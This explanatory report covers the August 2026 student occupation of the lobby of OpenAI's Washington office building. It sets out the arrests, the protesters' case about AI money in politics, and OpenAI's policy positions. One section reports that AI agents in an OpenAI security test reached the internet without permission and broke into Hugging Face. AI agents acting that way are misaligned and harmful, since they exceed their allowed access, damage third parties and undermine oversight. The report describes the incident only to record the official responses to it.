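# The August 2026 student occupation of OpenAI's Washington office building

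## What happened on 10 August 2026

On Monday 10 August 2026, more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the Gallup Building in Washington, D.C., where OpenAI has an office it calls the Workshop. After about two hours, police arrested 13 people for unlawful entry, which in the District of Columbia means entering property without lawful authority or staying after someone in charge has said to leave. The activists accused OpenAI of buying political influence while its industry put their jobs and water at risk.

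Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT organised the protest. Sunrise Movement is a youth climate organisation that now also campaigns against the political power of technology companies, and QuitGPT is a 2026 campaign to boycott ChatGPT. The protest was one of many "Dump Big Tech" actions that August, in which protesters asked politicians in more than 20 states to cut ties with technology companies and refuse their money.

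Little has been published about the afternoon, and most of it comes from two news reports. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026), published by the technology site Futurism, drew on a Metropolitan Police Department incident report and a joint statement from the organisers. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site that clearly sympathises with the students, took its timings from Sunrise and quoted two people, both on the protesters' side. OpenAI and the building's owner do not appear to have published anything about the protest.

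### The building and the office

The Gallup Building is at 901 F Street NW in Penn Quarter, a downtown neighbourhood some blocks east of the White House. Its older part is a Masonic hall, which the DC Preservation League's *Old Masonic Temple* dates to 1867–69. According to Architizer's *Gallup Building*, a later redevelopment added 130,000 square feet to the hall's 32,500. The polling company Gallup gave the building its name and has its headquarters there. Architizer describes Gallup as the primary tenant, although Gallup says it restored the property itself in 2000, which might suggest that it owns the building.

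OpenAI is a fairly small tenant. Washington D.C. Economic Partnership's *Capital Insights* (2026) put the company's new office at 14,500 square feet, about 9 per cent of the floor space Architizer gives for the whole building. Hoodline's *OpenAI Turns Penn Quarter Office Into AI Showroom For Power Brokers* (2026), an AI-assisted local article that draws on the Washington Business Journal, places the office on the fifth floor, with a few standing desks and plenty of room for meetings and demonstrations. An AI-assisted article is weak evidence on its own, but LoopNet's property listing, *The Gallup Building*, offers up to 14,539 square feet on the same floor, so the location is probably right.

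OpenAI had announced the move a year before the protest. In July 2025, the news site Semafor reported that the office would be a base for OpenAI's policy work and a showroom for its products, and that the company had already named it the Workshop (Albergotti, 2025, *OpenAI to open first DC office to push policy goals*). OpenAI still had few staff in Washington at the time. Chan Park, who leads the office, told a business lunch in the spring of 2026 that there had been "just a handful of us" when he joined two and a half or three years earlier, and that the team would soon leave its shared office space at WeWork.

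Axios (2026) interviewed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, in the new office on Tuesday 12 May. The office officially opened the next day, as the company announced in its newsletter, *Intelligence as a Utility*. Its first outside visitors were local tenth- and eleventh-graders who hoped to go to college and had come for a lesson in using AI. The office was not quite three months old when college students came to protest in August.

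Wilkins and Common Dreams describe the Workshop as a lobbying office, while OpenAI presents it as a place for trainings and discussions. It is also a workplace, and OpenAI's advertisement for an administrative job requires attendance there at least four days a week. Neither news report establishes whether any employees were upstairs on the afternoon of the protest.

### The afternoon

According to Common Dreams, before the protest Sunrise, QuitGPT and the Young Democratic Socialists of America, the youth section of the Democratic Socialists of America, taught students how to organise their campuses against "tech companies propping up authoritarianism". Common Dreams does not give the place or time of the training, and it is unclear whether the session was held that same morning or prepared anyone for arrest. Wilkins names only Sunrise and QuitGPT as organisers of the protest itself, so the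 Young Democratic Socialists may have been involved only in the training.

The students entered the lobby at about 12:30 pm, going by Sunrise's account, which puts the arrests at 2:30 pm, two hours after the occupation began. Wilkins also says the occupation lasted two hours, but he was working from the organisers' statement, so his figure may not be independent. Both outlets report more than 30 activists, but these counts may not be independent either, and neither outlet attributes the number to the police.

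Once inside, the group unfurled a large banner that read "Stop Stealing Our Future". Some held signs saying "OpenAI bought my Senator". Photographs by Earl Aguila, which Futurism published with Wilkins's article, show the banner, the signs and the arrests.

The sources are less clear about how far into the building the students got. Wilkins places them in the lobby of the Gallup Building. Common Dreams places them in the "front lobby of the office", which could mean OpenAI's own reception area, but its photo caption describes them as protesting outside the office. Gallup's instructions to guests say that visitors must report to a security officer on the first floor (street level in American usage) and show identification before using the lifts. A crowd could stand in the entrance lobby without passing that check, but would have trouble reaching OpenAI's office on the fifth floor. Most likely,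 the students occupied the entrance shared by all the tenants and none of them reached OpenAI's rooms. If so, Futurism's summary is wrong to say that police hauled 13 students out of OpenAI's office.

Wilkins uses the verb "storm" in his headline for the protesters and in his text for the police who ended the occupation. He does not attribute the word to the police report. Common Dreams calls the protest peaceful. The descriptions differ mainly in tone, since a crowd can enter a lobby abruptly and then sit there without hurting anyone.

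According to the police report that Wilkins obtained, officers arrested 13 people for unlawful entry and sent seven to the First District station for processing, four to the Second and two to the Third. Sunrise also counted 13 arrests. There is little reason to doubt the number, since the police and the people they arrested had different reasons for keeping count.

A day later, Wilkins wrote that the identities and whereabouts of the 13 were still unclear. The organisers and reporters called them students, but the police report, as Wilkins relays it, refers only to people.

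It is also unclear how many of the group had come prepared to be arrested. If more than 30 took part, at least 18 went home. Raya Gupta, a student organiser who attended, said in the organisers' statement that "my friends chose to risk arrest", which suggests that some had decided beforehand and that she may not have been one of them. Sunrise has divided participants this way before. At a 2024 sit-in at President Biden's campaign headquarters in Delaware, one student took part as a member of the "green team" and police did not arrest her, according to *AU student arrested with Sunrise Movement protesters at Biden campaign headquarters* (2024) in American University's student newspaper, The Eagle. A similar arrangement would explain the numbers in August 2026, but so would police telling everyone to leave and 13 people refusing. The published accounts do not establish which happened.

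### Super PACs, lobbying and the choice of August

The signs about a bought senator referred to a kind of spending other than direct company donations. American law bars corporations from giving money to candidates for Congress. Individuals may give up to a limit, which for the 2025–26 elections was $3,500 per candidate for each election.

A super PAC can spend far more than that. PAC stands for political action committee, and the "super" kind may raise unlimited sums from companies and individuals to spend on elections, but it must not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. These committees date from 2010, when a federal appeals court held that the government could not cap donations to groups that spend independently of candidates. They spend mostly on advertising. A senator knows before she votes that a super PAC could pay for a month of television advertisements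 praising or attacking her.

Lobbying aims to change what an official thinks or does, while a super PAC tries to change who holds the office, and the two follow different rules. A company that lobbies pays its own staff or an outside firm to meet legislators and officials, argue for or against bills, and suggest wording. It does this whether or not an election is near, and it reports its spending to Congress every quarter.

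In 2026 the AI industry was paying for both election campaigning and lobbying. Common Dreams reported a projection that Leading the Future, the largest pro-industry super PAC network, would spend $200 million on that year's elections. An opinion article in Common Dreams put OpenAI's own federal lobbying at $2.22 million for the first half of the year, a record for the company and nearly twice what it had spent before. The figures are hard to compare, because one covers a network with many donors over a whole election and the other covers a single company over six months. But they show why campaigners worried about money in politics would look first at the super PAC. The students' signs named OpenAI, which is linked to the network through its president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife are among the network's main funders.

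The date was chosen because Congress is in recess for most of August, when its members go home to their states and districts to hold public meetings and, in an election year, campaign. Common Dreams links the recess to the decision to hold actions in more than 20 states, because local groups could put their demand to politicians in person. The student groups were only one part of these actions. People's Action, a national network of community organisations, told its supporters a week ahead that it would mobilise with the Athena Coalition, Make the Road States and others to demand that elected officials "dump Big Tech".

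The recess was an awkward time for a protest in Washington itself, though, because many of the senators accused on the signs were out of town. That may be part of why the organisers chose a company's office as the target. Neither of the two news reports quotes them explaining the choice.

The sit-in took place twelve weeks before the midterm elections on 3 November, when voters would choose the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Candidates were still raising money, super PACs had yet to run most of their autumn advertising, and politicians could still renounce the industry's support before anyone voted.

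### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was already under scrutiny that month over a separate security incident. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had reached the internet without permission during an OpenAI security test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to share. On 3 August, 15 states called on OpenAI to halt such tests until it showed that it could run them safely, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 28 other House members wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to demand the incident logs and answers to more than 23 questions, as Casar's office announced in *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026).

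Nothing published connects the letter with the sit-in, and the shared date looks like a coincidence. The parts of the protesters' statement that Wilkins and Common Dreams quote do not mention Hugging Face. Gupta spoke there about jobs, drinking water and elections. Sunrise's executive director, Aru Shiney-Ajay, raised similar issues, along with data centres and what she called "legalized bribes".

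The campaign did take up runaway AI by the end of the week. *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue* (Bishop, 2026), published by the technology site GeekWire, reports that demonstrators walked into the lobby of OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle, on Friday 14 August. They wore hot pink vests marked "AI agent", carried balloons, and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI".

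## The students' case

Raya Gupta, the student organiser, and Aru Shiney-Ajay, Sunrise's director, made the protesters' case in public. Neither news report names Gupta's college. Shiney-Ajay is much better known. The Los Angeles Times (2024) traced her activism to her late teens, when she visited family in India and saw relatives live through floods in Kerala and record air pollution in Delhi. She recalls in her essay *The Climate Movement Must Be A Movement Against Fascism* that she dropped out of college at 19 to run Sunrise's training programme. Like the 13 students, she had risked arrest, and police arrested her in July 2024 at a protest outside the office of J.D. Vance, then a senator and candidate for vice-president.

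Gupta said that her generation had no guarantee of jobs after college, clean drinking water, or any power left in politics, "since our elections keep getting bought by Big Tech". She said that doing nothing now would put their futures in great jeopardy. Shiney-Ajay accused "tech billionaires" of building unpopular data centres, taking away jobs and polluting the planet. She said the companies were spending on elections because they know how unpopular they are and have to pay to stop regulation.

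Neither of them argued step by step, but their statements together come to roughly this:

1. AI companies threaten the jobs that students expect to have and the water that communities drink.
2. Most of the public would regulate these companies more strictly.
3. The companies know this, and they and their leaders spend heavily on elections to prevent it.
4. The spending succeeds, so ordinary politics (voting, petitions, meetings with legislators) is blocked.
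5. When ordinary politics is blocked and the harm is serious and close, people may disrupt, even if they break a minor law.
6. Disruption can win what ordinary politics cannot.

Conclusion: young people should disrupt now, and accept arrest if it comes.

The first four premises closely follow what Gupta and Shiney-Ajay said. They did not state the last two, but the argument fails without them. Someone could agree that AI money has captured Congress and still think that occupying a lobby is wrong or useless.

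### Public opinion and the "broken link"

Good polling, some of it from OpenAI itself, supports the claim that the public wants regulation. Gallup found in September 2025 that 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development, according to Common Dreams. Yoder (2026) reports in *Climate Activists Take on a New Foe* that Gallup also found 75 per cent of Democrats and 63 per cent of Republicans opposed to data centres in their own area. These majorities are large and cross party lines, but the polls don't measure how much people care. A voter can favour strict AI rules and still choose a candidate because of rents or abortion, in which case Congress might ignore the majority even if nobody had paid it to.

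Shiney-Ajay made the same argument about climate change before she made it about AI. In *Rising to the Moment*, an essay on Sunrise's strategy, she cites polls in which 65 per cent of Americans support regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant and 72 per cent support a transition to clean energy. She writes that this support would easily become law in a working democracy, and she blames its failure to do so on a "broken link" between the public and a government that answers to fossil fuel and pharmaceutical companies. If the government now answers to AI companies too, a climate group has reason to protest against them, because corporate influence over government obstructs both causes.

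Her main example is Build Back Better, President Biden's large spending plan, which Congress cut down into the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. "Blocked" is too strong a word for this, because the act that passed was still the largest investment in climate action in American history. The argument is more plausible if the fourth premise means that industry money often delays or dilutes what a majority wants, and that the delay itself does harm.

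The organisers had reason to think delay would be harmful in 2026. QuitGPT's Action Network petition, *No AI money in politics*, warned supporters that "real regulation might come too late" if the industry bought politicians that November. Spending on one election may give a company a friendly Congress for two years, and AI was changing much faster than that.

Shiney-Ajay went further in August and said that the companies were "sending us careening into fascism". Sunrise's recent history shows that it means this literally. The numbered argument does not depend on this claim, because a student could worry about her job and her senator's donors without believing that the country was becoming a dictatorship.

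### How a climate group came to OpenAI's door

Young activists founded Sunrise in 2017. A year later, its members occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, who was about to become Speaker of the House, to demand a Green New Deal, a plan for public investment in clean energy and jobs. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, newly elected to Congress, came to support them. Yoder credits the protest with making the plan a subject of national debate. On this view, which illustrates the sixth premise, a few dozen or a few hundred young people in the right office can change what politicians talk about.

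The closest precedent for the August 2026 occupation is Sunrise's 2024 sit-in at Biden's campaign headquarters in Wilmington. About two dozen activists entered the building and called on Biden to declare a climate emergency. Police detained 21 of them and prepared charges of criminal trespass and disorderly conduct, according to WHYY's *Young climate activists arrested at Biden's Wilmington campaign headquarters*. As in Washington two years later, a small group entered an office building in an election year, and most of the coverage was about the arrests. But in 2024 Sunrise was addressing a politician directly, and he partly agreed with it.

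In 2025 the group turned to protesting against President Trump's tax and spending bill. On 3 June, activists lay under white sheets and flowers outside senators' offices, beside a sign that gave the cause of death as cuts to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Unicorn Riot's *Sunrise Movement Activists Organize Senate Disruptions to Stop Trump's 'Big Beautiful Bill'* (2025) reports that police made several arrests. AI was a side issue in that fight. The bill at first included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate removed it.

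Sunrise also protested over the bill at Sam Altman's San Francisco home on Sunday 6 July 2025, two days after Trump signed it. The protesters walked there because Altman had praised Trump and backed the bill, according to Campbell (2025), in *Protesters rally outside of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's SF home*. Ashmu Murakami of Sunrise talked about tax cuts for billionaires and lost food assistance, and did not mention AI in the remarks Campbell quotes. A neighbour who works in tech did mention it. The neighbour rang the doorbell, got no answer, and left a message that objected to "burning all these fossil fuels to power your AI systems".

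Sunrise members rang the bell at Sam Altman's house nine months before the attacks with which their protest is easily confused. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the house was attacked twice in three days in April 2026, the first time with a Molotov cocktail. Sunrise says it rejects violence.

Sunrise changed its official mission that autumn. In the essay, Shiney-Ajay explained that the group had started 2025 with a campaign to make polluters pay for climate disasters, but getting young people to join "felt like pulling teeth" because they were more worried about Trump. On 5 September, 74 per cent of delegates from its local branches voted to take on authoritarianism as well as climate change, according to The Intercept's *Sunrise Movement, Founded to Fight Climate Change, Pivots to Fighting Trump* (2025). Critics had complained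 for years that Sunrise strayed into other left-wing causes. Shiney-Ajay replied that the wider mission was still a way to win federal climate law.

Data centres then gave the group a climate cause that was both local and popular. By June 2026, Sunrise branches were fighting them in Dallas, Denver, Pittsburgh and Lansing, and Shiney-Ajay told Yoder that the building boom could undo much of the progress on clean energy. The group was short of recruits, and the cause's popularity was probably part of its appeal. Evan Sutton, an anti-AI advocate whom Yoder interviewed, openly calls the data centre fight strategic as well as important. But tactical reasons for making an argument do not make it unsound, and Shiney-Ajay had already warned in her 2025 essay on fascism that generative AI could end many people's careers, so the concern about jobs was not invented for the sit-in.

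Sunrise's demands have since grown well beyond what the August protesters asked of politicians. It was a partner in a national walkout on 20 October 2026 whose slogan was "Freeze AI Now", according to Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*.

### QuitGPT and its millions

The organisers of the QuitGPT boycott said in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with the whistleblower-support group Psst.org, that "the spark was really the Greg Brockman donation". OpenAI's president and his wife had given millions of dollars to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. News reports usually trace the boycott to OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon instead. The organisers expected the donation to be a huge story, and when it wasn't, they posted about it on Instagram. They say the first post got 20 million views.

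The Pentagon agreement made the boycott famous. In late February 2026, OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which was already supplying the Defense Department, rejected new contract terms that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said could allow mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI then announced its own deal for the Pentagon's classified systems. In a statement carried by Euronews (2026), QuitGPT accused Altman of having "swooped in" and agreed to "killer robots and mass surveillance". OpenAI said the contract allowed neither, and on 2 March it announced further safeguards (Local News Matters, 2026). Landymore reports in *The Rage at OpenAI Has Grown So Immense* that Altman conceded the deal had been "rushed".

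On the evening of Tuesday 3 March, QuitGPT supporters picketed OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Landymore puts the crowd at about fifty. In Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*, a reporter who was there counted about three dozen people and found that they agreed on little beyond their dislike of the deal. One was worried about data centres and water, another about billionaires, and a computer science professor warned of human extinction. Most of the people the reporter spoke to used AI regularly, and several were loyal customers of Anthropic. The reporter thought the group might be the "first draft" of a movement.

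QuitGPT claimed millions of supporters at the time. FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* gives a figure of more than 2.5 million, which covers people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using ChatGPT, or only shared news of the boycott online. By June the campaign claimed four million on its website, based on signatures, social media shares and app usage data, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. In the Psst.org interview the organisers claimed four and a half million and estimated that they had directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations. Psst.org did not verify either number.

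If the estimate is right, fewer than one in twenty of the people QuitGPT counts had cancelled a paid subscription because of the campaign, though some of the rest presumably had no subscription to cancel. QuitGPT's count of millions is best understood as a measure of attention. The few dozen protesters on the pavement are a poor measure of support too, since the protest was hastily arranged and took place in one city on a weekday evening. For a boycott, 200,000 cancellations would be a respectable result, although FOX 13 puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. The students' claim to speak for a majority has to rest on the opinion polls, because QuitGPT's figures can't support it.

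QuitGPT's organisers deny Wilkins's claim that it is an anti-AI organisation. They told Psst.org that they would end the boycott if OpenAI's executives stopped all donations to Trump and to technology super PACs, and if the company refused to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. Brockman has since moved some way towards the first demand. He reportedly will not pay the rest of his pledge to Leading the Future (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*).

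QuitGPT and Sunrise had also worked together on election money. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* is the campaign site of a coalition of more than 50 groups, including Sunrise. The coalition asks politicians to pledge to reject Leading the Future. The site includes a tracker headed "Did ChatGPT Buy Your Rep?", and signs in the Gallup Building directed the same accusation at the Senate.

### What politicians were supposed to do

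The sit-in took place on the second day of Dump Big Tech, a week of action from 9 to 16 August. The groups involved had different complaints. People's Action told its supporters that families were paying for data centres' energy and rationing water so that the companies could use it. Other groups cared most about surveillance or immigration enforcement. All of them demanded that elected officials break with the technology companies, starting by refusing their money.

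A candidate can't easily refuse a super PAC's money, because the money never goes to her and the super PAC can run advertisements in her favour without her consent. She can, however, turn down its endorsement and say publicly that she doesn't want its help. QuitGPT's petition allows for this, at least in part, because it asks politicians to condemn Leading the Future's efforts as well as to reject its funding.

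Direct donations are simpler, and a march in New Jersey that week was about one of them. More than 100 high school students and other young people marched through Summit to confront Representative Tom Kean Jr., a Republican, according to the organisers' press release, *Palantir Tracks, ICE Attacks*, published by Insider NJ. They wanted him to return $7,000 from Peter Thiel, the billionaire co-founder of Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration enforcement agency ICE. They also wanted him to stop taking money from AI companies, which presumably means money from the companies' employees or a committee they fund.

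Thiel's donation was small by the standards of 2026, but it was the legal maximum for the primary and general elections combined. Kean could have returned it. The press release includes no reply from him. It also accuses him of trading more than $90,000 worth of AI stocks while in office, which would give him a personal stake in the industry's success regardless of who funded his campaign.

The organisers in Summit were Make the Road Action New Jersey, the Climate Revolution Action Network and the state's Working Families Party. Sunrise and QuitGPT were not among them. The organisers planned to talk to 100,000 voters in Kean's district about his record before November. So the campaign as a whole did not believe that elections were hopeless, and neither does Sunrise, which endorses candidates and celebrated on its website in November when its co-founder Will Lawrence won a seat in Congress.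 The students in Washington may have seen disruption as a way to make such efforts more effective, rather than as a replacement for them.

### Why a policy office

The choice of the Workshop, OpenAI's showroom for policymakers, fits the organisers' argument that companies have too much influence over politicians. Common Dreams said OpenAI had lobbied for a ban on state AI laws, legal immunity if AI contributed to mass deaths, and defence contracts.

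A data centre would have suited the students' complaint about water better, but protesting there would have weakened their argument that politics was blocked, which was mainly about Congress. Opponents of data centres were often succeeding through ordinary politics. They blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first three months of 2026, Yoder reports, and in June Seattle's city council voted unanimously to suspend approvals of large new data centres.

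The engineers who build the technology can refuse to work on a product, but they don't vote on federal law. OpenAI's laboratories in San Francisco would have been the right place to address them, as the picketers did on 3 March when they chanted "Quit your job!" at the employees.

The Workshop was still an imperfect target because Leading the Future is a separate organisation from OpenAI, and the money the signs referred to came from Brockman and other donors, not from the policy staff on the fifth floor. A protester could answer that the lobbying and the election spending help the same people get the same laws. But shared interests would not show that anyone in the building had bought a senator.

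### Allies in Congress

Several members of Congress were already asking for much the same thing. Greg Casar, the Congressional Progressive Caucus chair who wrote to Altman on the day of the sit-in about the Hugging Face break-in, had recently urged fellow Democrats to reject the industry's campaign support. Leading the Future, which backs candidates in both parties, had endorsed Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat. Casar predicted that the group's donors would become "as toxic as AIPAC", the pro-Israel lobby whose spending has divided Democrats. He and two colleagues also introduced a bill to tax large AI companies and use the money to create jobs for people who lose theirs to automation.

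Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who usually votes with the Democrats, has introduced a bill to abolish super PACs, and Ro Khanna of California is a co-sponsor of the House version, according to Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI*. Ocasio-Cortez has concentrated on data centres. In March 2026 she and Sanders proposed a national moratorium on building them, and at a later hearing she held up jars of brown water from a Georgia county where Meta had built one. Eight years earlier, she had stood with Sunrise in Pelosi's office for a similar cause.

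The students could point out that none of these bills had become law. But Casar's own case for refusing the money depends on ordinary politics still working. He told the television channel MS NOW that more than 75 per cent of Americans want sensible AI rules, and that Democrats who clearly took their side should win them over, "even if it means we don't win over all the money". If he is right, a candidate can win votes by campaigning against the industry's spending, and the fourth premise is weaker than the students believed.

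## OpenAI's case

OpenAI appears to have made no public reply to the occupation, so this section draws on what the company had already published, mainly a newsletter from the week the Workshop opened and a policy agenda from June 2026. OpenAI wrote neither with the protesters in mind, but they cover jobs, data centres and regulation, and in them the company asks for several things its critics also want.

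### What the Workshop is for

OpenAI describes the Workshop as a place for "much needed conversations about who will really benefit from AI", where people who live or work in the Washington area can also practise using it. The programme is meant for elected officials, regulators, civil servants, teachers, workers, non-profits and business leaders. OpenAI scheduled three training sessions for the opening week. The school pupils on the Wednesday morning came through DC CAP, a charity that helps local students get to college. Thursday's session was for older adults, with the seniors' organisation AARP, and Friday's was for veterans hoping to move into work with AI.

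These sessions belong to the OpenAI Academy, a training programme that had held nearly 100 events since January 2025. Another session, *ChatGPT 201 For Midterms*, offered journalists in Washington help with using ChatGPT to cover the 2026 elections. The company also runs a series of talks called the OpenAI Forum, whose recent events in the city had covered the workforce and AI infrastructure, two of the students' subjects. These talks may not have included much disagreement. The speakers listed for one of them, *The Infrastructure Race*, came from OpenAI, Nvidia and Oracle, which all have a commercial interest in building more data centres.

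Training people to use a product is also a way to win them over, and OpenAI has been open about this. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told Albergotti in 2025 that the technology was "our best advocate, our best educator, our best lobbyist". OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) names four lobbyists, including Chan Park, who leads the office. It is fair to call the Workshop a lobbying office, but pensioners and teenagers also go there for lessons.

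### Jobs and a share of the wealth

OpenAI (2026) published its policy agenda on 3 June. Sam Altman was due in Washington the same day to see White House officials, the Republican Speaker of the House and Bernie Sanders, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO to Share Oversight Ideas in Wake of Trump AI Order* (2026). The ideas he was bringing included some vehicle for passing AI's profits on to consumers.

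For workers, OpenAI supports public investment in training, regional "hubs" that connect employers with unions and colleges, and help for small businesses that want to adopt AI. It also wants better public data on how AI is changing jobs. Most of this would help people who keep their jobs or can find new ones. For everyone else, OpenAI raises larger ideas, including portable benefits, such as health insurance that follows a worker from one employer to the next, and a public wealth fund, in which a government invests on behalf of its residents and can pay them part of the returns.

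Lehane had argued for sharing the money a few weeks earlier, in Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026). He compared it to how Alaska shares its oil and gas revenue with residents, and warned that bad politics could crush the AI companies if they found no way to do something similar. "People need to feel like they're gonna have a piece of this," he said. He was appealing to the companies' self-interest, which makes it easier to believe that he meant it.

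OpenAI's position had changed since the previous summer, when its main answer to fears about jobs was to give more people access to AI tools. Albergotti objected at the time that someone who lost a job to AI might use it to start a business but could not get health insurance for their family from it. Portable benefits would partly address that objection.

OpenAI promises very little here. It says it will work with policymakers on a plan that "contemplates" these measures, but doesn't say how much AI companies should pay into a wealth fund or which taxes they should bear. Representative Greg Casar's bill to tax large AI companies and spend the money on jobs is much firmer. A student worried about finding work after college could agree with nearly everything OpenAI says about the economy and still have no specific commitment to rely on.

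Lehane also disputes how bad things will get. In April he told Fortune (2026) that the debate had two extremes: people who expect everyone to live by the beach painting watercolours, and "doomers" with a very dark view of humanity.

### Data centres

OpenAI's firmest commitment is to cover the electricity costs it creates, so that its operations do not raise prices for others. It wants state regulators to require the same of every data centre through a "large load tariff", a separate set of charges for very big customers. When a data centre connects to the grid, the local utility may need new power lines or generating plants. If the utility spreads that cost over all its customers, households pay part of it. The tariff OpenAI supports would charge the data centre for any extra cost it creates.

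OpenAI offers less on water, which Gupta mentioned, than on electricity bills, which she did not. It supports rules that make companies disclose how much water they use, and it supports reporting on cooling systems that use little water or recirculate it. But disclosure does not limit consumption. OpenAI also wants exceptions for security, trade secrets and "commercial sensitivities", so a company that considered its water use commercially sensitive could withhold the figure from a town that asked for it.

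OpenAI says that every site in Stargate, its data centre programme, has a plan drawn up in consultation with the local community. It also supports incentives for builders to hire apprentices and sign agreements with unions. These incentives would improve the construction jobs, but Common Dreams reported complaints from communities that data centres bring little long-term employment.

### Safety rules and preemption

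OpenAI asks for regulation of its most advanced models, some of it compulsory. The agenda supports California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which all deal with "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems. OpenAI says they emphasise public reporting on catastrophic risks and safety incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and enforceable penalties for developers that neglect their duties.

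The company wants Congress to pass a similar national law, which would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI, to evaluate the most capable models and monitor progress towards AI that can improve itself. This goes further than the executive order that President Trump signed the day before the agenda came out, which only asks companies to submit models for review voluntarily. OpenAI backed the order and worked on it with the White House, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence on government. The company may see the order as a first step. A sceptic would reply that OpenAI helped to produce a voluntary system and has so far done no more for a compulsory one than write in favour of it.

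A federal law can also override state laws on the same matter, which is called preemption. Common Dreams reported that OpenAI had pushed to ban states from writing their own AI regulations. OpenAI's position in June was narrower. The company supported preemption only once "a comprehensive federal framework" was in place, and only for state laws that address "the same frontier safety risks". On a plain reading, states could still regulate data centres, chatbots for children and the use of AI in hiring. The ten-year ban that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have stopped states from regulating AI without creating federal rules to replace theirs.

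The accusation fits OpenAI's earlier position better than its current one. In March 2025, the company asked for relief from state AI bills in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, as part of its proposals for the White House's AI plan. Lehane now talks of "reverse federalism", in which several states adopt similar rules and Congress then builds on them.

People can still disagree about the newer position, because OpenAI does not say how strong a federal law must be to count as comprehensive, or ask that states be allowed to set stricter rules. If Congress passed a weak law and called it comprehensive, California could lose the power to pass a stronger one. People who think the industry has captured Congress have good reason to worry about this, unlike those who trust Congress more than fifty state legislatures.

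### One rulebook and rapid building

Other parts of the industry are more hostile to state laws than OpenAI is. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm whose founders help fund the super PAC Leading the Future, has long warned against a "patchwork of state laws". In 2025 Leading the Future and Build American AI, an affiliated non-profit that does not have to disclose its donors, ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption.

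The argument about a patchwork of state laws is reasonable. A developer usually offers the same model in every state, so conflicting laws would impose different definitions, reports and deadlines on a single product, and the strictest state might in practice set the rules for the whole country. A large company can hire lawyers more easily than a start-up can. But the argument is weak when the laws resemble one another, and OpenAI says that the Illinois bill "closely mirrors" the frameworks in California and New York.

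The case for building quickly rests largely on competition with China. In Axios' *OpenAI's Chris Lehane* (2025), Lehane said that whichever country won the race would build "the AI rails for the world". He was arguing that copyright law should not stop American companies from using data when Chinese companies would ignore such limits. The same reasoning applies to power plants and building permits, since any delay in the United States would give Chinese developers time to catch up. OpenAI also says that data centres bring economic growth when companies plan them with local people.

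These two arguments often appear together, but they can favor different laws. A strict national law would satisfy anyone who wanted one rulebook, but it might slow the industry more than several mild state laws would. In his May interview with Axios, Lehane said the companies need light regulation and government contracts. This suggests that they care at least as much about what the new rules demand as about who writes them.

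### The Illinois bills

On the day of the sit-in, Common Dreams also reported a charge that OpenAI had sought legal immunity in cases where AI causes mass killing. The best test of this charge is OpenAI's conduct in Illinois. Neither Gupta nor Shiney-Ajay mentions the charge in the remarks the outlet quotes, so it may be the outlet's own.

Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator in Illinois, introduced Senate Bill 3444 on 4 February 2026, according to the trade news site PPC Land. The bill would have protected developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms", defined as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). This included cases where AI helped someone to create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. To qualify, a developer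 would have had to publish its safety plans and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

OpenAI supported SB 3444. A spokesperson said the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. A somewhat stronger defence is that nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose tool, and a company that could be ruined by lawsuits over any one of them might not release a useful model. Under the bill, a developer would have known in advance what it had to do to be protected from such lawsuits.

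But the bill required very little in return. Munis found that it provided no way to enforce the safety plans. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told her that the law on highly dangerous activities does not usually consider a company's state of mind, so a test of intent or recklessness set the bar "very low". Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on stricter liability bills, called the approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic publicly opposed the bill in April, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". As OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic had something to gain from criticising the bill, but its criticism was much the same as the professors'.

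Transformer reports that some OpenAI employees also expressed disappointment over the company's support for the bill, and that staff had taken complaints about some of its policy actions to the global affairs team. In a tense meeting in May, employees pressed Lehane about the company's links to Leading the Future.

OpenAI then dropped SB 3444 and endorsed SB 315. It announced the endorsement on 13 May in a newsletter that also announced the opening of the Workshop but did not mention SB 3444. SB 315 sets requirements for safety practices and incident reporting, and requires large developers to let independent auditors check their compliance. The bill passed soon afterwards. Build American AI endorsed it only after it passed, and a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed it.

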